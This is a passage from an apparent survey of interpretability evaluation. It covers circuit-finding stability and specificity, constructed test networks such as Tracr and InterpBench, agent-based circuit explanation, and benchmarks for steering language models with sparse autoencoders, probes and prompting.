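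Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that the index treats all edges as equally important, so a circuit with a stable core would look unstable if its less important edges changed. They tested only EAP and related methods, though any method that averages noisy scores and applies a cutoff could be similarly unstable.

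### Different circuits that do the same thing

If two circuits share few edges but work equally well, they may contain different mechanisms or different parts of the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied only the words, drawing them from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

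They used ACDC, which tries removing edges one at a time and permanently drops those whose removal barely changes the output. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was similarly small in the other four models, but it was statistically reliable in all five. A researcher who looked only at edges might therefore conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

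To test whether edges found in only one condition were specialised for that condition, the researchers added them to the edges common to all five. Edges specialised for rare words, for example, should have improved accuracy mainly on rare words. Instead, the average improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on the edges' own condition, depending on the model. Adding the same number of random edges had almost no effect. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

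The researchers trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and found that their tests detected the difference. Their main conclusion is that different edges are not enough to infer different mechanisms. This conclusion makes the instability that Méloux and colleagues found less worrying for claims about what a model can do with a set of edges, but it undermines any claim to have found the only circuit.

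Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, even if the method selected only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that this practice inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. MIB limits this problem by counting every edge a circuit keeps toward its size.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with MIB's ranking. In models above 160M parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%. These circuits contain 3% to 9% of the edges, a range that hardly affects CMD. The two results don't contradict each other, because MIB's baselines don't include ACDC and the study uses different tasks, models and measures. But they suggest that the winner on MIB may be a poor choice for someone who needs a small circuit.

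### Is the circuit specific to the task?

A circuit can be faithful and stable but contain little that is specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits across six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and both ARC sets, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring 10% of nodes as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of nodes that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with whole components as nodes and once with individual MLP neurons.

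Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the damage with that from other tasks' circuits. For example, if a task loses 60 points of accuracy without its own circuit and an average of 50 without another task's circuit, the specificity gap is 10 points. The results with EAP-IG were:

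| Nodes | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent but almost entirely unspecific. A researcher who removed the addition circuit's components, for example, would learn little about addition in particular. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. Circuits of SAE features, which the researchers tried only in Gemma-2, showed much the same pattern as circuits of neurons.

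The lack of specificity comes from overlap between the circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These blocks may do general work that every task needs. Setting one to zero removes all of that work, which is much less selective than replacing its activations with source values, as MIB does. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used average activations instead of zeros, but averages also erase much of what a block does for a given input. Their results therefore don't rule out more specific effects from source replacements.

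The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. For circuits made up of whole components, the average Jaccard index between EAP-IG and relevance patching, another gradient-like method, was 0.23 on the same task. The index between EAP-IG's own circuits for two different tasks was 0.56. Much of what EAP-IG returns therefore seems to reflect its tendency to select certain components, particularly MLP blocks.

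### Confidence intervals for a circuit's score

The MIB and shared-task results have no confidence intervals, so it is unclear which of the small differences are real. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) offers a way to add them. Researchers first state which inputs and interventions their claim covers, then test a random sample of these and score each test between 0 and 1. The average score estimates the average across everything the claim covers, with a margin of error.

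Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin that holds for any such score:

margin = √[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

Here n is the number of tests and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.03. With 50 tests, the number of private multiple-choice questions in MIB, it is 0.19. Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the formula doesn't apply directly to MIB, but it suggests that a difference of 0.01 may mean little there. Testing both methods on the same questions would usually give a more precise comparison.

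This margin is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good is more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. At 2,000 tests, the simplest version more than doubles the margin, to 0.07.

A second version gives a much smaller margin when scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, it tracks an imaginary gambler who bets that the scores will not average out to that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the method rules out every value for which the gambler succeeds. In Asiaee's tests on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, this cut the margin from 0.07 to about 0.005.

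Those tests copied the activations of 3 to 13 attention heads from a normal run into a corrupted one and measured how much of the normal logit difference this restored. The 13-head circuit restored 97.2%. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 90% with 102 tests and at least 95% with 357. The simpler method needed 1,875 tests to certify 90% and could not certify 95% within 2,000.

A set of three heads recovered 96.4%, and 110 tests certified it at 90%. But these heads act late, and the activations copied into them already include the effects of earlier components. This makes the test much easier than MIB's, which also replaces the excluded edges that feed into a circuit. Asiaee also caps each recovery at 1, so the score can't show how often a circuit overshoots. If half the inputs gave 1.25 and half 0.75, the plain average would be 1, but the capped average would be 0.875.

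The certificate also holds only for the stated interventions. In a small image classifier, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer and checked whether the smaller network matched the original when the same units were swapped in both. It matched 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

A confidence interval of this kind describes one circuit that the researcher has already chosen. Méloux and colleagues measured variation that arises earlier, when a method chooses the circuit. A precise score for one circuit doesn't make the method more likely to choose that circuit again.

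## Test beds with the answer built in: constructed networks and generated texts

A circuit can be faithful, stable and precisely measured without being the one the model uses. Researchers can't check this in an ordinary language model because they don't know the true circuit, and published circuits are a poor substitute. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) swapped the activations of single components in GPT-2 Small during indirect object identification and found that some components outside the published circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Swapping the activations of the first MLP block, which the original study had not analysed, changed the answer in 99.9% of tests.

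Researchers have therefore built test cases whose causal structure they know in advance. They put this structure into a network's weights, the process that generates its training data, or the texts a model reads.

### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does, and others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

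Their main example is a program called frac_prevs, which computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". It sets a variable, is_x, to 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, then averages is_x over the current and earlier positions.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr computes which values each variable can take, translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, assigns these to layers, and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. The compiled frac_prevs model has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the output. An MLP block writes is_x, and an attention head in the next layer computes the average. The architecture also requires an attention layer at the start and an MLP block at the end, which do nothing in this model. A method for finding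 circuits should therefore return only the two working components.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and no two of its features share dimensions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr assigns operations to layers by rules of thumb, so its models often have more layers than they need.

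Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a linear map that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The frac_prevs model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed model for sorting numbers also got almost every answer right, but its layer outputs differed noticeably from the original's (an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed model apparently stored the position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though training had rewarded matching layer outputs.

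### Training a network to follow a given circuit

Gupta and colleagues take a different approach, which is to train a transformer so that it responds to interventions as the compiled program does. They first assign each component in the program's circuit to a component of the new network, for example an attention head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The other components stay unassigned. Each training step then uses a base input b and a source input s to compute three losses:

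interchange loss = L( P(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)) )

strictness loss = w × L( y(b), N(b, s, U) )

behaviour loss = L( y(b), N(b) )

P is the output of the program, N is the output of the network, and L measures how far apart two outputs are. P(b, s, V) is the program's output on b when variable V takes its value from s. Π(V) is the set of components assigned to V, U is a randomly chosen unassigned component, and y(b) is the correct output on b. The weight w ranges from 0.4 to 10 depending on the task.

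The interchange loss comes from interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. This loss trains the network to give the program's answer after a matching swap, and the behaviour loss keeps the network's answers correct when nothing is swapped. Neither loss tests the unassigned components separately.

Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in one assigned component. Two unassigned components could output x and −x, which cancel. The network would still answer correctly, and swapping the assigned component would always have the predicted effect. But if x is 1 in the base input and 4 in the source input, swapping only the component that outputs x changes the answer from 5 to 8. With squared error, the strictness loss for this swap is (8 − 5)² = 9 before weighting, so training pushes the network to stop using that component.

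Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they reached 100% on both interchange intervention accuracy and the strict version, which measures how often swapping an unassigned component leaves the output unchanged. They then measured each component separately in the 17 networks they evaluated. The most influential unassigned component in any of these networks changed 9% of outputs, and nearly all the other unassigned components changed none. In networks trained without the strictness loss, several unassigned components had much larger effects.

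The penalty still allows an unassigned component to make a constant contribution. If the component outputs 2 on every input, a swap replaces 2 with 2 and the loss is zero, but setting the output to 0 would change the sum. This seems to matter in practice. Replacing unassigned components with their average activations had almost no effect, but in one network, setting them to zero changed the output in 75% of tests for the median component. Gupta and colleagues accept that the built-in circuits may not be entirely true, although they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The safest reading is that the circuits are correct for swaps between inputs, so a method that relies on zeroing may reasonably return a different circuit.

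InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. One implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, and the other 85 implement RASP programs, 59 of them from the earlier TracrBench collection. On the 16 main networks, ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, clearly beat a method that trains a mask over components. Earlier comparisons had not shown which was better. ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients were statistically indistinguishable, while plain EAP did poorly.

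### Finding the right edges and finding a faithful circuit

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network on indirect object identification for MIB. Because they knew which edges belonged to its circuit, they could score methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge gets a higher importance score than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Suppose a method gives two circuit edges scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and three edges outside the circuit scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The circuit edge has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing should average 0.5.

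| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP with source activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

This order is quite different from the faithfulness ranking. EAP-IG-inputs had the best faithfulness overall, but here it only ties with information flow routes, which use no interventions and produced much less faithful circuits. Exact patching had the best CMD on indirect objects in GPT-2 (0.02), but here it does worse than random scores.

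The ranking of the two versions of EAP also depends on the test. On GPT-2, EAP had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.03 with source activations, which the faithfulness test also uses, and 0.29 with average activations. The version with average activations does slightly better on the AUROC test, which compares edges with a known list.

We should expect the two scores to disagree somewhat. Suppose a circuit has ten edges, three of which carry nearly all of the effect. A method that ranks those three first and the other seven at random would find very faithful circuits, but its AUROC would be only about 0.65, because AUROC counts every true edge equally. A faithful circuit therefore doesn't have to include all the edges the model uses, and a method that is good at finding faithful circuits may be mediocre at finding all of those edges.

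These figures don't yet show which method is best, however. They come from one small network, while the faithfulness scores come from ordinary language models, so the network rather than the score could explain the change in order. Random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5, which suggests that gaps of a few points mean little. The results for plain EAP also conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues, who found it clearly worse than EAP with integrated gradients.

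The 0.28 for exact patching is particularly odd. Using fewer examples and testing edges one at a time may have lowered the score here too, but noise or missed edges should pull it towards 0.5, not far below. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the scores contain information about the circuit. Many of the circuit's edges may have had negative effects, which would put them at the bottom of the ranking.

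### Do constructed networks resemble ordinary ones?

The main objection to these test beds is that a method that succeeds on a constructed network may not succeed on an ordinarily trained one. Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their InterpBench networks are realistic. For the frac_prevs task, the weights in one layer have nearly the same distribution as in a network trained normally on that task, unlike Tracr's weights. They also ran ACDC on InterpBench, Tracr and normally trained networks for 11 tasks and replaced the components it rejected with average activations. Accuracy in the InterpBench networks followed accuracy in the normally trained ones more closely than accuracy in the Tracr networks did.

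This shows that InterpBench is more realistic than Tracr, but the normally trained networks in the comparison were also tiny and had only one task each. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, which is a large part of why its circuits are hard to find.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that InterpBench serves as a "worst-case analysis", because a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple network won't give faithful results in a large language model. Lindner and colleagues similarly call evaluations on compiled models a minimum bar.

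The reply works only if the constructed networks are easier in every way that matters to the method. They are smaller and simpler, but Gupta and colleagues also found that their gradients were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to 100% on both accuracy measures. The researchers suggest that these small gradients are one reason plain EAP did badly. In MIB's ordinary models, plain EAP often found quite faithful circuits, which shows that it can be useful where gradients are normal, though not that it finds the right edges. A failure on InterpBench is therefore a good reason to look for a flaw in the method, but researchers should first rule out the unusual training as the cause.

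InterpBench is also limited to whole components. Its training determines what should happen when an attention head or MLP block is swapped, but not how that component encodes its variable, so it can't be used to check whether DAS finds the right direction. Gupta and colleagues propose training networks at the level of subspaces, which would make this check possible.

### Can agents explain a known circuit?

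Knowing the program behind a circuit also lets researchers test explanations of what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) introduced AgenticInterpBench, which uses 84 of the InterpBench circuits. An agent (a language model that can write and run code) receives a circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, and has to describe what each component does and what task the whole circuit performs.

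The agent also gives each component one of five labels. In frac_prevs, for example, the MLP block that detects "x" is an "indicator" and the attention head that averages is an "aggregator". The researchers derived the correct labels and descriptions for all 163 components from the RASP programs. They left out indirect object identification because an agent might remember the published explanation instead of working it out.

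The HyVE agent examines a component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it with interventions such as swaps. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. Two judge models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted.

| Model | Correct labels | Component descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran |
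|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 120 MLP blocks, matching the 120 components labelled "mapper", "combiner" or "indicator", and 43 attention components, matching the 43 labelled "aggregator" or "router". If the labels do divide by component type, calling every MLP block a mapper and every attention component an aggregator would be right 64% of the time without any experiment, compared with 67% for Qwen.

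The judges' scores for the descriptions, from 0 to 1, are a better measure. The best average was 0.59, so even the strongest models often gave partly or wholly wrong accounts of components. Gemini identified the overall task correctly 83% of the time, but an agent can infer much of the task from the five examples without understanding the components. Human graders agreed well with the judge models on a sample of ten tasks, so unreliable grading probably isn't the main reason for the low scores.

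Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually based their initial hypotheses on what they had observed. Failures more often came later, when an agent designed an incomplete test, wrote code that didn't run, or finished without settling on a hypothesis.

They also tried HyVE on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model. Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. This is encouraging given the objection about constructed networks, but it is only one circuit, and its explanation had already been published, so the agents may have had some of the answer already.

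### Known structure in the training data

Researchers can also leave training unchanged and control the process that generates the data. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with four hidden states and six visible tokens. At each step, this process produced a token that depended on its current state, then moved to the next state at random. From the first state, for example, it stayed put with probability 0.7, moved to the second with probability 0.2 and moved to the third with probability 0.1.

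X kept these probabilities fixed and varied how clearly the tokens revealed the state, with easy, medium and hard versions. It trained five networks on each version. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible prediction loss, so the results below all come from networks that had learned the task.

The main question was whether a network's activations move between four clusters the way the process moves between its four states. X sorted activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the states using labelled examples, and counted how often one cluster followed another in new sequences. The score is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and recovered probabilities of the next state, which is 0 for a perfect match. Always giving each state a 25% probability would score about 0.37.

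| Activations or labels used | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled cluster labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

On the easy version, the trained network seems to recover the hidden process very well, but only slightly better than the untrained network. When tokens reveal the state clearly, any network that passes along information about its input will have activations that cluster by state. Only the medium version gives evidence that training added something, with an average improvement of 0.049. On the hard version, the score is no better than with shuffled labels.

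The probe results also call for caution. An ideal predictor tracks how probable each state is given the tokens so far. A linear probe recovered these probabilities well from the trained networks, explaining 92.5% of their variance on the easy version, but it did about as well on untrained networks. The last four tokens alone were at least as informative.

In one intervention, X replaced an activation with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one. If the clusters matter to the network, a replacement from a different cluster should change its prediction more. The extra change, again measured by KL divergence, was 0.227 on the easy version, 0.072 on the medium one and 0.002 on the hard one.

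Another test replaced the activation with the average of a chosen cluster and compared the prediction with the true token probabilities for that state. On the easy version, the divergence between the two fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right cluster's average and rose to 0.938 with the wrong cluster's. The clusters therefore influence the trained networks' predictions, even where the transition scores alone were not enough to establish that training had created the clusters.

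These experiments have a limitation that InterpBench does not. X's data came from a known process, but how the networks predicted the data was unknown. A network can predict well by tracking the probabilities of all four states without ever being in one definite state. The poor match on the hard version may therefore mean that four discrete states are the wrong description of the network, in which case the test was right to reject that description.

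### Known structure in the texts

Some benchmarks test explanations of how a concept in a text affects a model's output, such as how much an applicant's education affects an automated judgement of a CV. They change the input and don't intervene directly on the activations, so a good score shows that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour, but not where in the network the concept is or how the network uses it.

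Abraham and colleagues released an early example, CEBaB, in 2022. People edited restaurant reviews to change one concept at a time, for example from good service to bad. The difference in a model's output between the original and edited reviews served as the true effect of that concept. Many popular explanation methods did no better than a simple baseline that compared the original review with another existing review.

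*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) identifies limitations of CEBaB: its reviews are short, it covers only four concepts, and an editor's idea of what should change may not match how the concepts are related. LIBERTy replaces the editors with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept's value from its causes and random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from the resulting values.

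In the CV dataset, for example, gender can affect education and work experience, which in turn affect the applicant's quality. To change the gender in an example, the researchers keep the noise fixed, recompute every concept that depends on gender, and have GPT-4o write the statement again. They also keep the same fictional author and outline, and make GPT-4o's output deterministic, so the two versions don't differ by chance. The other two datasets cover diagnosing diseases from forum posts and predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses. The texts average over 300 words.

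The true effect of a change is the model's class probabilities on the new text minus those on the original. Toker and colleagues measure how close an explanation comes to this effect. Many explanation methods give importance scores on an arbitrary scale, so the paper also introduces order-faithfulness, which checks whether an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes for each class.

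| | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of changing education | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| True effect of changing age | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| **True difference** | −0.25 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Explained effect of changing education | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Explained effect of changing age | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| **Explained difference** | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |

The differences have the same sign for two of the three classes, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. Guessing the signs would give about 0.5.

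The best method, a form of matching, scored 0.74 on average over five models and three datasets. For each text, it finds an existing text that has the new concept value but is otherwise similar, then compares the model's outputs on the two. It judges similarity by the activations of a separate model trained on the same prediction task. Asking a language model to rewrite the text scored only 0.49, although this approach had beaten matching on CEBaB. LEACE, the only method here that intervenes inside the model, removes a concept from the activations. It scored 0.46 on the disease dataset, the only one the researchers tried it on.

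Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting did well on CEBaB because language models are good at imitating human editors, whose edits defined the right answer there. If so, benchmarks that treat human edits as the truth can reward imitation. In LIBERTy, a correct change must also follow the causal model. But LIBERTy has its own bias, because the texts available for matching come from the same causal model and the same writer as the test texts, and a real collection of CVs would not offer such close matches.

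The dataset also shows how strongly each model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, which they did not train on the generated data, were less sensitive to race, gender and age, and attribute this to the developers' efforts to reduce bias. There are exceptions, such as the workplace-violence dataset, where GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than the other four models did (0.724, against 0.691 for the next highest). The lower sensitivity elsewhere could also simply be because these two models were not trained on the data in which the researchers had made race, gender and age predictive.

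## Steering free text: success, coherence and the comparison with prompting

In the tests described so far, researchers knew which word or answer a successful edit should produce. Steering usually has a looser goal, such as making a model mention yoga in whatever it writes. Many different passages would meet that goal, so benchmarks can't rely on an answer key and usually have another language model judge the text.

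Steering also leaves the strength of the edit open. An interchange intervention takes its new value from a real source input. In steering there is usually no source, and the researcher adds a multiple of some direction w to the activation h, often at every token:

h′ = h + αw

With h = (1, 3) and w = (1, 0), h + αw is (3, 3) at a strength α of 2 and (21, 3) at a strength of 20. If no ordinary text produces a value as large as 21, the output may become incoherent. There may also be no single strength that works for every input. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. A benchmark therefore has to measure both whether the concept appears and whether the text is still good.

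### Editing through lenses, autoencoders and probes

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of interpretability methods in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They treated several methods as versions of one procedure, which encodes an activation as readable features, edits one feature and decodes the result back into an activation.

- The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, so each feature is a token.
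- The tuned lens does the same after a trained linear adjustment.
- An SAE has learned features, which people or language models must label afterwards.
- A probe has a single feature, and its weights serve as the direction to add.

The lenses could only read activations, so Bhalla and colleagues added a decoder, an approximate inverse of the lens matrix, to turn edited features back into activations. To make an edit with a lens or an SAE, they set the chosen feature to α times the largest feature value. For example, if "music" has the top score of 5 and "yoga" has a score of 2, an α of 1.5 raises "yoga" to 7.5. For comparison, they also tested prompts asking the model to talk about the topic, and steering vectors computed as the difference in mean activations between contrasting sets of sentences.

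The evaluation used ten topics, including yoga, coffee and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that mention the topic. For coherence, a Llama model rated each output's grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings (correlations of 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the text).

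The success rate means little without the coherence score. The strongest logit-lens edit made Gemma-2 name "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" as its favourite song and then repeat the word until the output ended. This output counts as a success but scored only 3 for coherence. A slightly weaker edit produced a sensible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica, which scored 7. Bhalla and colleagues also tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, but it was misleading because repetition is easy to predict.

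The lenses did best among the interpretability methods. When coherence stayed within one point of the unedited model's average, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. The other methods generally needed larger edits and gave worse combinations of success and coherence. The probes did worse than the lenses even though the probes had perfectly classified their training and test sentences on every topic. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the probes' results to spurious correlations and the SAEs' results to bad labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to represent beans.

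The topics favoured the lenses. A lens feature is a token, and the test checks whether a particular word appears. When the researchers moved on to religious language, gendered language and writing in French, no interpretability method did well consistently, and they couldn't use the logit lens for French at all. Prompting gave a better trade-off than every intervention on the simple topics and generally did best on the complex ones too. (They left it out for GPT-2, which can't follow instructions.)

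### AxBench: 500 concepts and three ratings

Ten topics are too few to rank methods reliably. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. It took the concepts from the labels of public SAE features and gave the trained methods 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

The steered model then answers ten everyday instructions at 14 strengths. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to evaluate it. A judge model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

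score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any rating is 0, the overall score is also 0. An unsteered response that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, unlike in RAVEL, where trivial edits get about half the maximum score.

AxBench also uses AUROC to measure how well each method detects the concept in a text. Results are averages over all four layers unless the column is labelled with a single layer.

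| Method | Detection | Steering | Steering, 2B, layer 20 | Steering, 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | – | 0.676 | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.151 | 0.191 |
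| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.132 | 0.186 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.128 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.108 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.024 |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to both detect the concept and steer towards it. LoReFT trains an edit to the activations in a small subspace. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, and their conclusion that fine-tuning beats steering depends partly on that classification. Prompting beats all the interventions regardless of how they are classified.

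The lowest nonzero overall score is 1, which a response gets when all three ratings are 1. SAE-steered responses averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of them scored zero, even at the strength chosen for each concept.

A method that detects concepts well does not necessarily steer well. The linear probe detects concepts almost as well as any method but steers worse than an SAE feature that detects them poorly. Choosing the SAE feature by how well it detects the concept raises its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but makes steering slightly worse.

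### Did AxBench underrate sparse autoencoders?

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs' poor results came at least partly from their automatic labels, which often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. If a feature labelled "coffee" really represents beans, the judge will fail it even when it correctly steers the text towards beans.

Choosing features differently does improve steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguished features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model write certain words. Features with a strong effect on the output steered much better, while features that only responded to relevant input were relatively ineffective. This probably explains why selecting features by detection didn't improve steering in AxBench. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via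 Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the SAE feature labels. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and matched features to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering reached about the same AxBench score as LoRA had in the original study. A random sample of 100 features with the old labels scored about as badly as before, which suggests the improvement came from the selected features and their new labels.

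The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs, though, because the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' original concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, apparently because they were simpler, so LoRA might have too. The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods used the same labels. SAEs nearly matched prompting on the concept rating but still scored lower overall.

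The procedure also starts from features that match a tag well, so it shows that some SAE features steer well but not that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to responses that clearly included the topic.

### Interventions in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (2025) collects many tests for comparing SAEs, four of which edit features. One is a version of RAVEL, and another is unlearning, which *AbsTopK* (2025) describes as setting features for hazardous biology to negative values whenever they activate. The unlearning score is the largest loss of hazardous knowledge among settings that leave accuracy on general questions almost unchanged.

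Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as biographies in which all the doctors are men. The researchers delete the N features most associated with gender and measure how much more accurately the probe then identifies professions. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a probe trained directly on the profession gets 90%, the score is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5.

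Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each class, such as each profession. Deleting the N features that matter most to the "nurse" probe should lower that probe's accuracy but not that of the others. If the nurse probe's accuracy falls by 30 points and the others' by 5, the score is 0.25.

SCR and TPP measure the edit's effect on a probe, not on the language model's written output, so they share the limits of probes.

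Both tests have a more basic problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

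For TPP with 50 features, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another before researchers could tell them apart from a single run of each. With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP scores even fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features so that he could calculate how good each SAE was. When many features were deleted, SCR gave better SAEs lower scores. He concludes that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs.

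RAVEL's Disentangle score did better. It was one of seven measures out of 34 that could detect differences between closely related SAEs. But Chanin couldn't check it against known features, because computing it requires intervening on a real language model.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that briefly fine-tuning one type of SAE improved scores on SCR and TPP but worsened them on RAVEL and unlearning. Given Chanin's evidence, the drop in RAVEL deserves more weight than the gains in SCR and TPP.

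### Side effects beyond fluency

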